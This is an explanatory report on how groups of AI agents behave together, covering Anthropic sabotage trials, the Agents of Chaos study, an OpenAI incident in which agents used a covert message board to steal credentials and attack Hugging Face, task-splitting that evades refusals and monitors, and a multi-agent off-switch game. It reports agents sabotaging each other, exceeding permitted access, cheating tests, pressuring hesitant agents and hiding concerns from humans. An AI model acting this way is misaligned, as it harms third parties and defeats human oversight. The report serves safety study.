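Making agents more suspicious would help them deal with a lying scout but hurt when one colleague holds the decisive fact, and making them more trusting would do the reverse. Anthropic therefore argues that no single level of trust can fix both problems, and that agents need something like the human institutions that make trust conditional, such as reputations and courts.

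### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based another trial on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the server code of one web service from Python into a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the server code was on a fourth. No agent knew about the others when it started. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

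The trouble started when one agent replaced another's version with its own. The displaced agent could see that its work was gone, but it could not tell whether the cause was a fault, another agent with different instructions or an attacker. Agents running on every model quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them.

The displaced agent then restored its version and tried to protect it. The other two found that their work had vanished and that something was now keeping them out, which looked even more like an attack. Each defensive step gave the others stronger evidence of hostility, which prompted stronger defenses. The agents went from undoing each other's changes to shutting down each other's programs automatically, cutting off each other's access, and disguising their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's.

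Nobody had told the agents to attack anything. Each was trying to complete a reasonable task, and one agent doing the same task alone would have rewritten the backend without sabotaging anything. An experimenter could probably have found this tendency to sabotage more easily by letting one agent work while a script kept replacing its files.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
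- **Withdrawal** (Anthropic's word is "passivity"): all but one of the agents refused to go on taking part.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going after four hours.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

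The Mythos 5 result is one of the clearest forecasts from any open-ended trial. About 118 of 120 runs ended in a truce, so the true rate of other endings is unlikely to exceed about 6%. However, this forecast is for three copies of one model under one set of instructions, and three different models might reach a truce less often.

An operator also can't tell much from a final truce about what happened earlier in a run. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then undid this and made peace. An operator who checked after an hour could have found two agents locked out of a system that seemed orderly three hours later. Anthropic concludes that the more capable models were not simply more cooperative, because they could also use force faster and more successfully.

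Truces usually began when an agent worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. The agents left apologies in files or in the notes attached to their code, removed the harmful programs they had written, and asked for a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' tasks, leaving the system in a language those users had not asked for.

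Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. This is an interpretation of the transcripts, which researchers could test by telling the agents at the start that colleagues with different instructions were working on the same backend. If these older models still fought, ignorance of the others' goals could not be the whole explanation.

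### Six agents on a live server

Anthropic chose the tasks in its trials and kept people out of the runs. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead set up six agents in a live environment in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks using them, misleading them and trying to break them.

Four of the agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine that ran day and night, an email account, and files that preserved its memory between sessions. The agents talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. The agent software, OpenClaw, came with advice not to let untrusted people share an agent, but Shapira and colleagues deliberately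 did not follow it.

Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) lists 335 sessions and 707 file edits by three agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, over 22 days, but people started most of what the agents did. The software could wake an agent every 30 minutes or run tasks on a schedule, but the agents rarely used these features to pursue their own plans and kept asking for instructions. Scheduled tasks also failed often until a software upgrade on 10 February. The trial therefore gives less evidence about how agents behave without human direction than its length suggests.

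An observer can easily mistake a person's influence for feedback between agents. In one false alarm, two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, someone had been stepping in every few messages and getting them to write more.

Shapira and colleagues set out to create a real loop. They asked Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing, and it finished after about three minutes. When they asked it to keep updating a file and checking whether the file was out of date, Ash started two background programs with no way of ending and reported that the job was done. Next they had Ash compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare with the copy's. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not step in, and Flux ended the confusion itself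 after about six minutes.

Finally, the researchers told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's every message with a thought and a new question. The original version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that this exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The corrected version says it lasted about one hour, on 8 February, after which the agents stopped the scheduled tasks that kept it going. Shapira and colleagues collect proposed corrections, with supporting chat and session logs, on the paper's *Suggestions* page. The token count also fits the shorter time better. Over an hour, it averages 1,000 tokens a minute, a believable pace for two agents trading paragraphs, but over nine days it averages fewer than 300 an hour.

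The correction changes the meaning of the result because the two agents stopped within an hour without help. A nine-day exchange would have suggested that agents cannot stop answering each other. Before stopping, the two agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents. The opening question had been about coordination, but nobody had asked for a protocol.

### Agents that correct or mislead each other

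Doug and Mira gave the clearest example of one agent correcting another. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused but Mira agreed. Later their owner reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was trying the same trick on both of them, starting with harmless questions and working up to requests that exposed their file systems. Mira accepted the warning and said it would refuse such requests in future.

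The correction may not have lasted beyond that session, because Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. A forecaster who had read the conversation would have expected Mira to refuse the next request, but the files alone gave no reason to expect this.

Doug and Mira also shared practical knowledge. Doug had learned to download research papers and, when prompted, explained its method to Mira. The method failed at first because Mira's machine had no web browser and the website blocked it. The two agents then compared their machines and found another address that worked.

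The same habit of sharing can spread problems. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added invented holidays on which Ash was supposed to do things such as try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. Without prompting, Ash also sent the link to another agent, which could have given the researcher influence over that agent too.

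Agreement between agents could also create too much confidence. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the email, and on Discord each took the other's verdict as support. But they checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said an impostor controlled. If the story had been true, both would have been wrong for the same reason, so their agreement added almost no evidence that the email was false.

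Some effects reached beyond the laboratory. After a researcher pushed Ash into wiping its email setup to protect a secret, Ash's owner asked for a summary of the day, and Ash posted its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, acquaintances told the team that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing the secret. A test of Ash alone would not have included that other agent or its list.

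### Coupling, shared models and human instructions

Most of these findings have more than one cause. The way the table divides them is partly a matter of judgement, because the experimenters seldom changed one cause while keeping the others fixed.

| Finding | Coupling | Shared model | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 agents choose one branch name | Probably little, since they started together | Probably the main cause | Same task for all |
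| 2.4 million requests, 117 accepted | Each agent's requests crowd out the others' | Same plan occurs to all | Limited capacity and no way to coordinate |
| Prices match without messages | Agents read each other's listings | Similar responses to the same prices | Each agent maximises its own profit |
| Wrong votes with split facts | Early agreement discourages dissent | All members may undervalue their own facts | Experimenters divided the facts |
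| Three agents fight over a backend | Each defence looks like an attack | All copies draw the same hostile conclusion | Incompatible target languages |
| Ash and Flux keep talking | Each reply prompts another | Both run on Kimi K2.5 | A person told them to answer every message |
| Ash passes on the constitution | The link reaches another agent | Unclear | A researcher wrote and edited the rules |
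| Doug and Mira trust a circular check | Each takes the other's agreement as support | Both run on Claude Opus 4.6 | A researcher sent a misleading email |

Human instructions matter in nearly every row, and they are often the easiest cause to change. The three coding agents would have had much less to fight about if they had been given the same target language, and Ash and Flux would probably not have talked for an hour if they had not been told to. The effect of sharing a model is harder to judge, because every Anthropic trial described here used copies of one model in each group. Repeating the backend trial with three different models would show whether the hostility depends on all the agents reasoning alike.

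### Why these trials are seldom repeated

Open-ended trials are good for showing that something can happen. Shapira and colleagues compare their method to penetration testing, in which a security expert tries to break into a system. One success proves that a weakness exists, and they did not try to estimate how often agents fail. A more controlled experiment can count only the outcomes its designers thought of, and few would have thought of an agent mistaking its own messages for a twin's, or of three agents settling a dispute with a contest.

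Repeating a trial quickly becomes expensive. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler from scratch over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. At that price, ten runs with interaction and ten without would cost $400,000, and an estimate of spread from ten runs would still typically be off by about a quarter.

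Even with more money, a second two-week run of *Agents of Chaos* with the same people would have been a different experiment. The researchers changed their approach as they learned from each attempt, the software changed halfway through, and the agents carried memories from one day to the next.

The baseline can also be hard to define. A turf war requires more than one agent, and 80 agents cannot build one game if they never see each other's code. Separating them changes the task as well as the interaction. In the search for security flaws, for example, the independent agents had assigned areas and the swarm did not. Experimenters also need an outcome they can compare between runs. It is much harder to say how different two games are than to say that both are bad.

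The backend trial came closest to solving these problems, because it was short, ran 120 times per model and had four possible endings. The chance that two runs end the same way can be calculated from the share of runs with each ending. It is about 96% (0.98²) for Mythos 5, and would be 25% for a model whose runs were divided equally among the four endings. Experimenters could measure longer trials similarly by saving every virtual machine at an important moment, such as when the first agent finds its work gone, and restarting from there many times. If some restarts let the agents see one another's changes and others gave each agent its own copy of the backend, the difference in how much the endings varied would come from the agents' interaction after that point.

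## Reconstructions of two real incidents

Investigators can't rerun a real incident from a saved moment, as experimenters can with a trial, so they have to reconstruct it from records. The flash crash in US markets on 6 May 2010 and the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 both left unusually detailed records.

### The selling program in the flash crash

In autumn 2010 the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint reconstruction of the crash. It begins with a large investor that used a program to sell stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts but did not want to hold them for long, so they resold them within moments, often to one another. Those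 resales raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

A made-up example shows how resales change the loop gain. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells a tenth of the previous minute's total volume. If buyers keep what they buy, each contract the program sells adds one contract to the volume and therefore 0.1 contracts to the program's sales in the next minute. The gain is 0.1, and sales settle at about 1,111 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five more times within the minute, the gain is 0.6 and sales settle at 2,500. With nine resales, the gain reaches 1, and each minute the program sells 1,000 more contracts than it did the minute before, until it runs out.

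Tying sales to volume is a sensible rule if heavy volume means many buyers. But on 6 May, much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands again. As with the Amazon booksellers, testing the rule by itself would probably have found nothing wrong, because volume figures from an earlier day are not affected by the program's sales.

The fall in the futures ended when an automatic safeguard at the exchange briefly stopped trading in them. This gave buyers a moment to place orders, and prices began to recover once trading resumed. The halt is good evidence that speed mattered, since a few seconds without trading brought no new information about the companies whose shares had fallen. But the program kept selling during the recovery, so its sales alone cannot have been enough to push prices down. The loop also needed a shortage of buyers willing to hold what they bought.

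Researchers and prosecutors have since disputed how much each participant contributed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared trading records from that day with those from the three days before, and found that the fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Anyone who had studied those firms on an ordinary day could therefore have predicted how they would trade on 6 May, but not what the market would do. The finding fits later studies that concluded fast trading worsened the crash without causing it.

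US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not how much they contributed to the crash, and he had used the same method on many days when no crash followed. The crash may have needed some combination of the large seller, the fast resales, the false orders and the shortage of buyers. Testing this would require rerunning the afternoon with one of them missing.

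### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The records of the 2026 incident are richer, because the agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked. OpenAI published an account on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

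The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board inside a service they all used. Over five days, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

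| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service that held such notes, which erases them |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main board with a request for help |
| 9 July, morning | A newly arrived agent takes over that agent's work and begins to assign tasks |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
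| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, afternoon | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain |

### A board that came back

OpenAI erased the first board as a side effect of a repair in July, while responding to a compromised service and an outage. An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know how significant it was.

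Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were leaving each other messages again by the following afternoon. A few hours later, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 set up the board that most agents went on to use. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed traces of other agents working in parallel, and asked them for ideas. It did not know that other agents had already started a board elsewhere, so at least two groups arrived at the same idea separately within a day.

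The erasure removed the messages, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and a service they shared, the conditions that had produced the messages. They may also have learned the habit of leaving messages in training, because the internal model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that agents in training had sometimes improvised such channels, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour.

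This blurs the distinction between coupling and a shared cause. If the agents thought of a message board because they ran on the same model, and that model had learned the tendency from earlier agents that exchanged messages in training, then the shared cause was partly a result of earlier coupling.

### How agents joined

The board's growth slowed during its first six hours. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages after three hours, and 76 agents and 1,953 messages after six. So 23 agents posted for the first time in the second three hours, and the rate of posting fell from about 396 messages an hour to 255. Many more agents arrived on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches. The number of agents on the board is therefore a poor measure of how contagious it was, since part of the rise followed OpenAI's schedule.

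The change in the agents' behavior is much stronger evidence. Early on 11 July, only about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. Then 38148c, the agent that had posted the credentials, got into a server. A second agent repeated the result and posted it, and a third gave up another project, raised an alert and made a place on the board for work on Hugging Face. Within hours, participation had passed 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Of all 1,200 agents, a smaller share joined, about 58%, presumably in part because some had stopped before the attack or arrived after its peak.

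Sharing a discovery matters because most agents would not have made it on their own. Suppose an agent working alone has a 3% chance of finding usable credentials. Of 700 isolated agents, about 21 would find some. If the same agents share a board, one success is enough for all of them, and even 100 agents searching would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A forecaster could then be nearly sure that the group would get credentials without being able to guess which agent would find them. Testing one agent 20 times would more likely than not produce no successes.

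Excluding files, about 53% of the entries that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas, and 27% were questions or requests. Only about 5% dealt with coordination, such as plans, assignments and vetoes. These shares are approximate because the classification relied mainly on how messages began.

The agents' stated reasons support this. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. The model labelled 97 as interested in how the test was scored, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 25 as motivated by an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as motivated by helping peers. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, but if the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they saw an opportunity on the board that seemed useful for their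 own task.

Even so, the board could shape what an agent considered useful. Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained it. They had some reason to believe this, because the published version of the test includes such a check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version did not. Agents repeated the belief on the board and passed it to newcomers, and hundreds of them worked for days on a problem that did not exist. Before the attack began, some already had an answer that would have passed. A message from anyone who knew how OpenAI scored the test might have removed the main motive for the attack.

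### Assignments, pressure and copied habits

A few agents had far more influence than the rest. On 9 July an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841, but a much larger budget, posted an introduction on the board, and PHASEONE10841 gave it its notes. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. However, Hugging Face was never one of its main priorities, and it seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when the agents it had sent to look for a link to their own test found none.

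Some agents acted against their own interests after other agents pressed them. Several projects needed an agent to volunteer for something that would probably ruin that agent's own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed their score was already lost. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent's reasoning suggests it gave in, although the investigators could not confirm that it carried out the experiment. A motive to cheat for a higher score does not explain this behaviour, so it is some of the clearest evidence that messages changed what agents did.

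In a case OpenAI describes, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

The agents adopted rules for holding, approving and vetoing actions, but the rules worked unevenly. One agent waited for a colleague to return, announced a countdown, and acted only after nobody objected. Another announced a riskier plan and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, which was too short for most agents to see the message. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because most agents had no time to use the procedure for stopping a mistake.

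The spread of personal inboxes shows how hard it can be to tell whether agents are copying one another or acting alike because they share a model. An agent created the first known inbox on the evening of 9 July and announced it, but nobody posted there. About five hours later, a different agent made its own inbox because there were so many messages on the main board. Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently. Roughly eight hours after that, another inbox appeared, and within about seven minutes an agent had looked at it and decided to follow the new convention. The reasoning records show at least one case of separate invention and one of copying, but an observer with only the list of inboxes would see a habit spreading from agent to agent.

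Messages could also correct mistakes, though they amplified others. When some of the agents' machines restarted without warning, agents on the board first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the idea when others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. One agent volunteered to trigger a restart and never came back, and the others told everyone not to try it again. Later, some agents hurried their plans because a message predicted that the restarts would follow a regular timetable, but the next wave did not come when they expected it.

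### Agents that refused

At least one agent noticed signs of another agent's intrusion into Hugging Face, called it malicious activity in its reasoning, and decided not to take part. A different agent kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought this would be wrong.

One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to use it. It suspected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, so it asked the board to approve or veto the email. Agent 38148c vetoed it, and the first agent obeyed. Agent 38148c had itself found the credentials and the way into the server, so sorting the agents into well-behaved and badly behaved would not have predicted the veto.

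Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that actually alerted anyone. Some instead raised their concerns on the board, which only other agents read.

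### Why participation spread

The agents were probably misbehaving before they found the board. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. It also reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat and found the board while searching. Agents also participated more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, which gave them longer to search. Anderson infers that such agents may have been easier to influence, because they found in the board a justification for what they were already doing.

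There is some evidence that agents would use Hugging Face credentials without encouragement. On 13 May, an agent in a training run was looking for a missing file, found a user's publicly exposed credentials, and tried them. OpenAI mentions no message from another agent in its account.

Prior misbehaviour explains well which agents reached the board, but it explains poorly what happened on 11 July. Most of the agents that joined the attack that morning had been on the board for hours, working on other ways to cheat. Their tasks and model had not changed, but someone had since posted a method that worked. The timing is strong evidence that the agents influenced each other, mainly by sharing information, though it doesn't show how many would have joined if they had received the same information from a source other than a peer.

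A shared model can make that influence stronger, because one message can affect nearly all the agents in the same way. Sharing a model also seems to have made communication easier, since agents often understood very short messages that had little meaning out of context.

The records allow a rough comparison of two models. OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts because the agents had used the main board, and 122 of these, about 10%, came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol made up 5% of the roughly 700 attackers, about 29% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 62% for the internal model. This would suggest that how likely an agent was to join depended on its model. But 5% is a rounded figure, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or run at different times, so the true difference could be much smaller.

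OpenAI partly blames training. It trains its models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool, and it designed the internal model to be persistent and good at collaborating. It believes the model generalised from this to collaborating through whatever channel it could find. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but the company does not report a comparison with a model trained the same way without the collaboration tool. The rise could also reflect greater persistence or skill at cheating, both of which increased during training.

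Anderson reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one company's model. But Anthropic probably trains its models with subagents too, so this case does not show whether the behaviour comes from that training or from a more general tendency of capable agents to look for help.

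The explanations seem to apply to different stages. Impossible tasks and a readiness to cheat led agents to the board, and a habit from training probably helped them recognize its purpose. Shared discoveries then turned them towards Hugging Face, and they turned together because they mostly ran the same model. There is good evidence for the order of these stages but not for their relative importance, so an operator would have to guess which one to remove first.

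### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigation excluded the earlier boards in training, how the behaviour arose in training, and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

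Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. It also made ordinary mistakes, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. They checked what they could by hand and warn that other errors probably remain.

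The investigators' account improved greatly as they received more data. They started with about 285 transcripts, but when OpenAI later traced some 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, only about a quarter came from agents in that set. With the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators checked 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced the message for 93 of them, and a likely author for six more. They also had to estimate when most actions took place. In a check against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The order of events only minutes apart is therefore less certain than the jump in participation on 11 July, which took hours.

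### One history and no solo baseline

The reconstruction can trace how one agent's actions led to another's. An agent asks the board for credentials, another finds and posts them, and a third uses them and mentions the post in its reasoning. The regulators who studied the flash crash had records of trades but much less evidence of why each program or trader acted. An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of the real causes of its actions, but together with the messages it is much more convincing evidence of what led to what than timing alone.

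The reconstruction cannot show how else the week might have gone. The closest thing to a repeat run is that agents formed boards both before and after OpenAI erased the notes. After the events of May and June, someone who knew about the first board could reasonably have predicted another. There is no comparable repeat of the attack. If 38148c had stopped running a day earlier, another agent might have found the same credentials an hour later, or the group might have spent the week on a different target. The end of the episode was also partly an accident. The main coordinators stopped at the same moment on 12 July, before Hugging Face had locked anyone out. The investigators think some outside process shut them down, but they do not know what it was.

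The missing baseline is a more serious gap. OpenAI chose the transcripts because the agents had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so the set leaves out nearly all of the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not compare how often agents with and without the board attacked outside services. Even a complete set would not make the comparison fair, because the agents that found the board had harder tasks and had searched for longer. A fair comparison would take a controlled experiment in which agents with and without a board had the same tasks and budgets.

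In a related test after the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that it uses in its products. OpenAI does not report a test that compares agents with and without a board. The original model is no longer available for such a comparison because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use the model either.

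## Evidence on forecasting and stabilising group behaviour

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, a developer about to launch a group of agents has no record of what the group did, and usually has only tests of the agents one at a time. These tests forecast group behaviour best when they give the agent the same information it would get from the group. For example, De Marzo and colleagues could predict where groups of 50 agents would settle from how a single agent responds to majorities of different sizes.

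A test that gives an agent a task and an empty inbox measures how often the agent initiates harmful behaviour, but not how readily it follows other agents into it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* proposes that agents may rarely initiate a harmful shortcut yet often follow one that arrives as another agent's established plan. Suppose an agent initiates such a shortcut in one session out of 10,000. A tester who ran 1,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. A company that ran 100,000 sessions a day would get about ten a day, and the damage would depend on how other agents responded. The tester could measure that response by giving an agent a record of another agent taking the shortcut.

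*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) paired models so that one gave an opinion as a peer and the other made the final decision as a judge. The result depended more on the judge than on the peer. Across models and datasets, the standard deviation was 0.19 for judges' susceptibility and 0.10 for peers' persuasiveness. Greater certainty did not make a judge less susceptible, so a model's confidence when it works alone is a poor guide to how it will behave with other models.

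### Whether safety carries over from members to groups

A property is compositional if a group has it whenever all its members do. For example, if no agent ever writes in French, the group never does. Lacking a complete password is not compositional, because agents that each have only part of it may together have all of it.

Anderson argues that many safety properties can hold for each agent without holding for the group. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for espionage. The hackers had Claude divide the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then gave these to other Claude agents. An agent that reliably refuses harmful requests offers little protection if it never receives a request that looks harmful. Monitoring has the same weakness. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked each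 agent separately missed attacks divided in this way.

The hackers split up the work on purpose. A group can also lose a safety property when nobody is trying to remove it.

### Two agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can both act without permission when together.

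They begin with one agent and one human overseer. The agent can act at once, wait for the overseer to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. Acting is worth *u* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The overseer knows *u* but makes mistakes, and approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent does not know *u*. It believes that *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting allows the overseer to block a harmful action, but the overseer may also refuse a good one. Waiting is the agent's best choice exactly when

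|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The agent therefore waits if it is unsure enough about the value of acting. If σ² and β are both 1, it waits whenever μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48 if it runs alone, with a variance of 1 in both cases. If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to the first and 60% to the second, so the result is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with Agent 1's first.

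| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent switches off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both would pass a test taken alone. But when Agent 2 is present, Agent 1 does better by acting, whether Agent 2 acts (−0.10 against −0.18) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2's best reply is also to act (0.10 against 0.03). Both agents acting is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

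Agent 1 acts because, if it waited, the manager would run only Agent 2's campaign, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Once Agent 2 acts, adding Agent 1's campaign changes the result by 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, or 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). Agent 1 is also less uncertain about this change than before. It expects the change to be 0.384, with a variance of only 0.32. By the rule above, it would wait only if the expected change were no more than 0.16.

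Separate budgets would solve the problem because the two results would then add up. Agent 1's campaign would contribute *u*₁ whatever Agent 2 did, so Agent 1 would wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over to groups of any size when payoffs add up in this way, but it can fail when they depart from this even slightly. An agent with a mean of 0.4 stops waiting if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, because the total of 0.55 is above the limit of 0.5.

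In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the systems and the payoffs could not tell which would happen. A message such as "I will wait if you do" might lead both systems to wait. In the advertising example, such a message would not be enough, because Agent 1 would gain by breaking its promise.

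The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is among language-model agents, which may not compare payoffs so exactly. In the model, the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate and do not revise their beliefs. The failure in the advertising example also requires a fallible manager, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the manager always picked the best available option.

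### Organisations that behave less ethically than one agent

The experimental evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants to a business. One client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, and the lender Countrywide Financial had once raised its own through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and recommending misinformation brought more views. The other decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leaving patients untreated saved money.

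The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, a language model scored ethics from 1 to 7 using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents running on Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical.

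Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended not to think about ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents that did object often had no effect, because the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. A refusal that would end the job for a single agent may therefore only remove one contributor from a team. If each of eight agents had an independent 50% chance of refusing, and the others carried on without it, the work would stop only if all eight refused, which would happen 0.4% of the time.

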